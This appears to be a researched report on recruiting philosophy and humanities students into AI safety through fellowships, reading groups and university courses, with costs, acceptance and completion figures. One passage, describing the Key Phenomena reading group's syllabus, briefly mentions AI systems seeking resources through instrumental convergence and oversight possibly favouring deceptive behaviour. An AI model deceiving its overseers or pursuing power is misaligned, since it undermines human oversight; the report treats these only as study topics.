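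PIBBSS estimated that an extra fellow would cost about $30,000 for three months, or $10,000 a month. The Center for AI Safety's fellowship cost about $17,000 a month per philosopher, but that average included general running costs, which an extra PIBBSS fellow would barely increase.

The fellowship is still called PIBBSS. *Apply to the 2025 PIBBSS Summer Research Fellowship* announced a new track on cooperation in AI systems. The organisers planned two rounds in 2026. The summer fellowship in London offered $4,000 a month and help with housing. The first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, has about 20 places and offers $3,000 a month plus accommodation and workday meals.

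The invitation has become very broad. *Apply to the Inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* (2026) invites philosophers of science, mind and ethics, political and economic theorists, linguists, media scholars and people from "the humanities more broadly". Applicants are still expected to be at PhD level or above, or to have similar research experience. The organisation's newer programmes, however, are strongly mathematical, including two-year postdoctoral posts in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability and a six-week residency in applied mathematics. As of May 2026, LessWrong's page on PIBBSS had no retrospective for any round after 2024, so it is hard to judge whether the broader invitation has changed who gets in.

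Principles of Intelligence counts 73 alumni in government, AI safety labs and universities. It doesn't break the total down by discipline, and the total may include postdocs who simply returned to a university. The careers it publicises suggest different paths for different fields. Jan Kirchner, a neuroscientist, became a researcher at Anthropic. Herrmann is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina, and writes that the fellowship still influences how he thinks about his work. Eleni Angelou, who worked partly on the philosophy of science as a 2023 fellow, had a place on GovAI's winter fellowship in 2026. These success stories are too few to show what usually happens to a philosopher who takes part.

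### Three reading groups

A reading group costs far less than a fellowship and can admit people who are far from a PhD. PIBBSS had already written a course for its fellows. In 2023, *Announcing “Key Phenomena in AI Risk”* (Ammann and particlemania) opened it to outsiders as a free online reading group for people interested in conceptual research, especially those from philosophy, biology and the cognitive and social sciences.

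Key Phenomena in AI Risk focuses on the dangers of systems that pursue the wrong goal very effectively. Participants first ask whether an algorithm could reason about means and ends at all, and then why such a system would be hard to direct. Later weeks cover instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources, and the risk that overseeing a system may favour deceptive behaviour. The last topic is the way many separate systems could push the world in a harmful direction with none of them in charge. The course mostly leaves aside proposed solutions, so participants can follow it without knowing how engineers train models.

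The online AI Safety × Philosophy group of July 2026 has a wider syllabus, which includes consciousness, agency, power, metaethics (what moral claims mean and whether any are true) and what a good future would look like. The organisers deliberately chose readings and speakers with conflicting views, and they offer optional sessions with researchers.

An informal club at the University of California, Davis, which was recruiting its first members for autumn 2025, reads only the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Members work through his series "How do we solve the alignment problem?" one essay at a time, spending half of each meeting reading and half discussing. They start with practical questions about how much alignment is enough to avoid catastrophe, whether a single number can measure safety, and at what level of capability a pause in AI development would be most useful.

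The time these groups ask for varies a great deal:

| Group | Meetings | Reading beforehand | Total per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Phenomena, summer 2023 | 7 weekly, 90 minutes | At least 2 hours a week | About 24 hours or more |
| Key Phenomena, winter 2023–24 | 8 weekly, 90 minutes | At least 2 hours a week | About 28 hours or more |
| AI Safety × Philosophy, 2026 | 8 weekly, 90 minutes | Usually up to 3 hours a week | Up to about 36 hours |
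| UC Davis Carlsmith club | Fortnightly, 60 minutes | None required | About 4 hours in eight weeks |

The Key Phenomena totals would be a few hours lower if the introductory and closing weeks had no reading. Eight weeks of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the course many student groups used in 2022, would take about 32 hours at its usual pace. The two online groups therefore take roughly as much time as an ordinary introductory fellowship. The Davis club takes about an eighth as long, but covers only four essays in eight weeks.

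After the first round of Key Phenomena, the organisers responded to feedback by making the readings more focused and adding optional technical ones. They announced the changes in *Announcing new round of “Key Phenomena in AI Risk” Reading Group*, where they expected to run six groups of four to eight people. Each group would include a facilitator, leaving 18 to 42 participants in total.

AI Safety × Philosophy received more than 100 applications within a few days. Its organisers planned groups of six or seven, so 100 participants would need about 15 facilitators, who between them would spend 180 hours in meetings over the eight weeks, plus preparation. Some applicants had offered to facilitate, which would make it easier to staff the groups. The applicants included professors, postdocs and engineers as well as students, and filling in an application form takes much less effort than eight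 weeks of reading. The number of applications shows that people are curious about the subject, but it is weak evidence of how many philosophy undergraduates would finish a course like this at their own university.

None of the three groups has published a completion rate or any record of its participants' later careers. This is especially unfortunate for Key Phenomena, whose organisers chose people partly by how much they would gain from the group that they could not get elsewhere. The organisers had asked every applicant about motivation and previous contact with AI risk, so a short survey a year later would have shown whether they had chosen well.

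## How university groups choose between technical, policy and mixed intakes

In late 2022, a student who had just helped start an AI safety group at the University of Southern California asked organisers at Harvard and MIT whether it was worth recruiting non-technical members and running a governance course the next term, or whether the group should put that effort into its technical members. All the group's members were stronger in technical subjects than in philosophy, politics or economics. One of the organisers replied at length about research projects and programming practice but did not answer this question.

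AI Safety USC later offered one course for everybody, covering alignment and governance together in weekly groups of five to ten. Its undated syllabus lists philosophy, law, policy, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience as relevant backgrounds. The organisers kept the readings short and warned that people who already knew one half of the subject might find the other half less interesting. They give no enrolment figures, so it isn't clear whether listing philosophy attracted anyone from that field.

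A group founded at Oxford in early 2022 started from the opposite position. It aimed to increase the number and quality of technical people going into AI safety research, and it advertised to students interested in AI. Yet only 57% of the 65 people who signed up for its introductory course had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. About 28 came from other subjects, although the group hadn't targeted them. In footnotes to their account, the founders wrote that they were reconsidering the aim of producing technical researchers and did not necessarily endorse it. They also thought that targeting people interested in AI had given them an audience with less diverse views, and they were working to improve this. They later added that they had changed their objectives significantly and no longer endorsed everything in the account, but they didn't say what the new objectives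 were or whether they would recruit from particular subjects.

### One course or two

Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) expects applicants to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* to know the basics of machine learning, including how neural networks are trained. The eight-week course often uses research papers and leaves out governance. Students without that background can apply to AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship*, which has taken people from law, public policy and political science as well as technical fields. Each course has attracted more than 100 applicants at a time and accepted about half, and students may take both. The machine learning requirement therefore mostly determines which course a student takes, rather than whether they can join. Columbia's group, CAIAC, has the same arrangement and suggests introductory materials that applicants to its *Technical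 Fellowship* can study first.

Other groups also run two courses. In spring 2026, Nottingham's group, NAISI, had a technical course and a governance course, each with its own organiser. QuASI's *Reading Fellowships* in Queensland follow the same pattern. With separate courses, teachers can assume some common knowledge among the students in each, but the group needs people who can teach both.

In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Lucy and Josh describe their group's first year at the University of British Columbia (UBC), 2024–25. They had no facilitators for a governance course, so they ran a drop-in policy reading group instead. It took two to four hours a week to prepare and drew about five people per session. Their technical introduction accepted 32 people in its first term.

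A single course needs fewer specialists, but it has to suit people who know very different things. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) includes a self-paced introduction to machine learning before the material on alignment and policy. UBC sorted people into groups partly by technical knowledge. It also used a textbook of fairly even difficulty, because a class can be bored by a simple blog post and then lost in a technical paper. Durham AI Safety's *Our Programs* describes lighter introductory seminars for students of any subject, where organisers present the material and encourage "dumb" questions.

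Oxford's current group, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), which became independent in 2024, has tried a compromise between technical and policy intakes. According to OAISI's *About Us*, it supports both technical and governance work, and its introductory programmes assume no technical knowledge. In early 2025, OAISI taught everyone together for three weeks about the main risks and strategic questions, then split them into technical and governance groups for another three. Participants did all the reading in the two-hour sessions. Philosophers and programmers could therefore learn the same basic arguments before having to follow a machine learning paper.

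OAISI has found it harder to offer non-technical students something more advanced. It announced in *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) that its two-week summer bootcamp might have a new stream for generalists, who would practise forecasting, evaluating grants and communicating risk, and would need no technical background. The organisers warned that the stream depended on who applied, and later dropped it without giving a reason. They kept the technical stream, in which participants build a small language model.

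### Georgia Tech's figures for 2025–26

Georgia Tech's introductory course was purely technical in 2024–25. The group first involved public policy students and staff directly when it answered two federal requests for comment on AI strategy, according to Yixiong and Parv in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*. About a dozen members wrote the responses over roughly three weeks, and the effort grew into a governance working group. This let the group find out whether policy students were interested without having to write a syllabus first.

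The next year the group ran separate technical and policy courses. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has published the numbers of applications and acceptances, which give these rates:

| Course and term | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn 2025 | 150 | About 58 | 39% |
| Policy, autumn 2025 | 94 | About 22 | 23% |
| Technical, spring 2026 | 88 | 68 | 77% |
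| Policy, spring 2026 | 27 | 21 | 78% |
| Technical, whole year | 238 | About 126 | 53% |
| Policy, whole year | 121 | About 43 | 36% |

Policy applicants were much less likely to get a place in the autumn, but the difference disappeared in the spring, when fewer people applied. The organisers say they lacked the capacity to take several great applicants in the autumn.

The organisers estimated that policy cohorts ended at roughly 85% of their starting size and technical cohorts at roughly 50%. At those rates, if everyone accepted had turned up, about 37 people would have finished the policy course and 63 the technical one.

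The gap in dropout rates affects organisers' time less than it seems to. The organisers think five or six people is the best size for a discussion, so they suggest starting technical cohorts with 10 to 12 and policy cohorts with six to eight. After the usual dropouts, one facilitator would have about the same number of finishers in either course. The technical course needs more food and admissions work, and its early sessions are crowded.

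Georgia Tech doesn't list participants' subjects, and a computer scientist interested in regulation could easily have taken the policy course, so its figures don't show that humanities students are more reliable. The policy cohorts were also smaller, and the autumn one was more selective. About 28% of policy places went to people who weren't students, compared with 12% of technical places. The technical material may also have been harder. The organisers find it easier to keep people engaged in person, but that doesn't explain the difference between the courses, because 63% of policy participants were online, compared with 38% of technical ones.

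Results elsewhere also suggest that format matters. At UBC, participants in the technical course read during the sessions, over a free dinner. In the first term, 22 people answered a survey at the first session and 16 at the last, which suggests that the course kept about 73% of its participants. Georgia Tech set readings as homework, and many people didn't do them.

A policy-only group at George Washington University did much worse than Georgia Tech's policy course. Twelve people began its writing fellowship in spring 2026 and five finished (Robins, 2026, *Reflections on building an AI policy student group*). Participants had to attend eight workshops and write a think-tank-style memo, which is much more work than a discussion course.

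Georgia Tech plans to spend more of its fellowship on strategy and on why AI safety matters, and less on technical problems and papers. It also wants speakers to do the same, because audiences struggled to follow talks about single papers. The organisers are considering moving the readings into the sessions, as UBC and Oxford did. They presented these ideas as ways to improve the courses, not to bring in other disciplines, but the changes would also make the technical course easier for a philosophy student to follow.

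### What organisers thought in 2024

About 15 organisers voted on questions like these in August 2024 at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups. One proposal was that groups should select for talent over motivation, and so turn away a highly motivated applicant to a technical course who had no experience of computer science or machine learning. Three agreed and nine disagreed, and everyone wanted to discuss it. Only 2.5 votes supported making participants write code in introductory courses, with seven against. (The count included half-votes.)

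These organisers voted nine to two that groups should be selective, for instance by accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory courses. Most would therefore have chosen a keen beginner over a programmer with little interest. They also voted nine to two for doing the readings in sessions, which helps people who would get stuck on a technical paper alone.

The poll was small and covered people keen enough to attend a workshop. The proposal about talent also combined a general principle with a specific example, so some of the nine may have objected to only one of the two. Harvard and Columbia still ask for machine learning basics in their technical courses, and some groups required an introductory machine learning class at the time of the poll.

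### Keeping the group's focus

The same organisers voted eight to a half that an AI safety group should try to work with any AI ethics club at its university. Six wanted to discuss it further. They liked advertising each other's events, holding joint socials and inviting speakers together. But they were wary of running joint introductory courses with groups whose focus was very different, because the courses could dilute their own focus on catastrophic risk.

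The founders of UBC's group defined AI safety broadly, including bias, misinformation and deepfakes, but meant to emphasise catastrophic and existential risks. Most people who joined cared mainly about present-day harms and wanted to discuss those, and Lucy and Josh describe a "tug-of-war" over the group's direction. They advise groups that care most about catastrophe to start small, make that focus part of their culture and only then expand.

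The trouble probably had more to do with how the group described itself than with what its members studied. UBC's best advertising channel was department newsletters, including the computer science one, so many of the people who wanted to talk about bias may well have been computer science students.

Robins had a similar problem in Washington. He welcomed people with any view of AI, hoping that some would come to care about extinction as they learned more, but most of the memos covered what he calls "mundane" topics, such as deepfakes and mental health chatbots. He also kept the technical content light, and doubts that by the end most members could explain what a token is (the chunk of text that a language model processes). He would now spend more time on superintelligence and run more technical events. A broad start can sometimes work, though. At the University of Buenos Aires, where organisers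 introduced catastrophic risk gradually, a physics professor who had come to learn about reducing bias in her research became a regular.

Safety groups and ethics clubs also have common ground. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and safety papers more with risks from what AI systems might become able to do. Both covered transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn against the two sides sharing a venue but talking past each other, which could easily happen at a joint social. A joint session on how outsiders should audit an AI company would give both clubs something to argue about without requiring either to change its course.

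### Whom to recruit if time is short

Beliefs about how soon AI will transform the world also affect whom groups recruit. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) advises groups to concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a difference within two or three years. Its reasoning is that AI may soon be able to do nearly all remote work, including safety research, so a student who needs five years of training might be ready too late.

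This seems to favour technical specialists, but the essay also recommends more work on governance, because the field is young and newcomers have less to read before they reach the cutting edge. It recommends that groups try to attract graduate students in policy, and that they steer technically skilled students towards governance if those students could not contribute to technical safety within three years. The argument therefore favours policy students over philosophy undergraduates who need a doctorate to do philosophical research.

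Georgia Tech's organisers reached a similar view in 2025. Yixiong and Parv estimated that a good first-year student needs at least two years to become technically useful, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research. In autumn 2025, the group accepted 53% of master's students who applied to its technical course and 27% of undergraduates. But its policy course accepted 17% of master's students and 26% of undergraduates, so the group didn't favour graduates for both courses.

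One reader of the essay replied that people with little experience had often produced some of the best work in AI safety, and that undergraduates would often look more promising than graduates even over two years. The author found this encouraging, since undergraduates are easier to involve. An organiser at the University of Chicago made a different case for beginners in response to Georgia Tech's plans. He thought student groups could do the most good if transformative AI was at least five years away, so they should plan for that scenario even if it might come sooner.

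The essay's case for governance also has a weakness: people may be able to learn the subject quickly, but Robins points out that a government career can take a decade or more to build. If superintelligence is two or three years away, as he suspects, he finds it much less clear what training future officials would achieve. He still thinks a few well-placed people can matter, and believes that about a dozen activists may have helped to defeat a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025. Students can also contribute before they have a job by answering a government consultation, as Georgia Tech's members did.

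### What people do after the course

Technical students who finish the course often have nowhere to go next, a problem that organisers may reasonably raise as an objection to including non-technical members. Georgia Tech's organisers, who had found no "obvious next thing" for their graduates, asked some of them to choose mentors from SPAR's list of projects, propose ideas and spend a week or two on research. Nobody went on to pursue a project independently. At UBC, no one took up an optional project during the mid-term break, and two people came to a later project day in the week before final exams.

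The UBC course also seems to have changed few minds about careers. Participants rated, from one to five, their agreement that they intended to work on catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 at the first session to 3.69 at the last, but six fewer people answered at the last. If those six had averaged about 2.7 at the start, their absence alone would explain the whole rise. Lucy and Josh know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, and think the group helped cause at least some of those moves.

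Technical students have a clearer career path, though few of them reach the top positions. Policy students' prospects depend heavily on location. The George Washington group is three blocks from the White House, and three of its members reported getting a technology policy or think-tank role, with three more waiting to hear. Robins, one of its organisers, is fairly confident that at least three members are heading for careers in AI safety or policy that they would not otherwise have chosen. He worked about 15 hours a week running the group, and about five other organisers worked around five hours each. The total of about 40 hours a week is far more than most student groups can spare.

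A technical group can also lead people into policy. Georgia Tech reported in April 2026 that Gaurav Sett, who founded the university's group in 2022, was a doctoral student at the RAND School of Public Policy.

### Groups that look for philosophers

Few groups recruit philosophy or humanities students by name. USC's syllabus mentions philosophy as one of several backgrounds. A graduate student at Indiana University Bloomington wanted to start an association of graduate students in philosophy, along with some from biology and creative writing. In a Manifund proposal, *Graduate Students for Safe and Responsible AI (SAFARI)*, the student requested at least $9,200 for meetings, a reading group and the organiser's time. The student expected 20 to 30 members without advertising, but the proposal raised no money. The student had a $5,000 fellowship but said it would probably not be enough to go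 ahead.

Individual philosophy students have done well in groups that did not set out to recruit them. Carson Ezell, a philosophy undergraduate at Harvard, led policy research for AISST and won a place on the 2024 ERA fellowship, a research programme, where he worked on assessing the risks of AI agents. ERA's *Our Fellows* also lists a student of philosophy and computer science at McGill, an economics student at Cambridge and a social studies student at Harvard. All three worked on legal liability for AI or on punitive damages, the subject of a proposal by Gabriel Weil, a law professor who was an ERA mentor that year. So undergraduates could, without doing machine learning research, take up a question he had brought into the field. However, these are only the students who won places, and ERA does not say how many philosophy or law students applied.

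Others now run groups. In early 2026, OAISI's programme manager had a philosophy degree, and its president, James Lester, was studying economics and had been an ERA fellow in 2024. An adviser was studying philosophy, politics and economics, and one committee member had a master's in computer science and philosophy. In his profile on the group's website, Lester invites people from policy and "less technical" backgrounds to get in touch.
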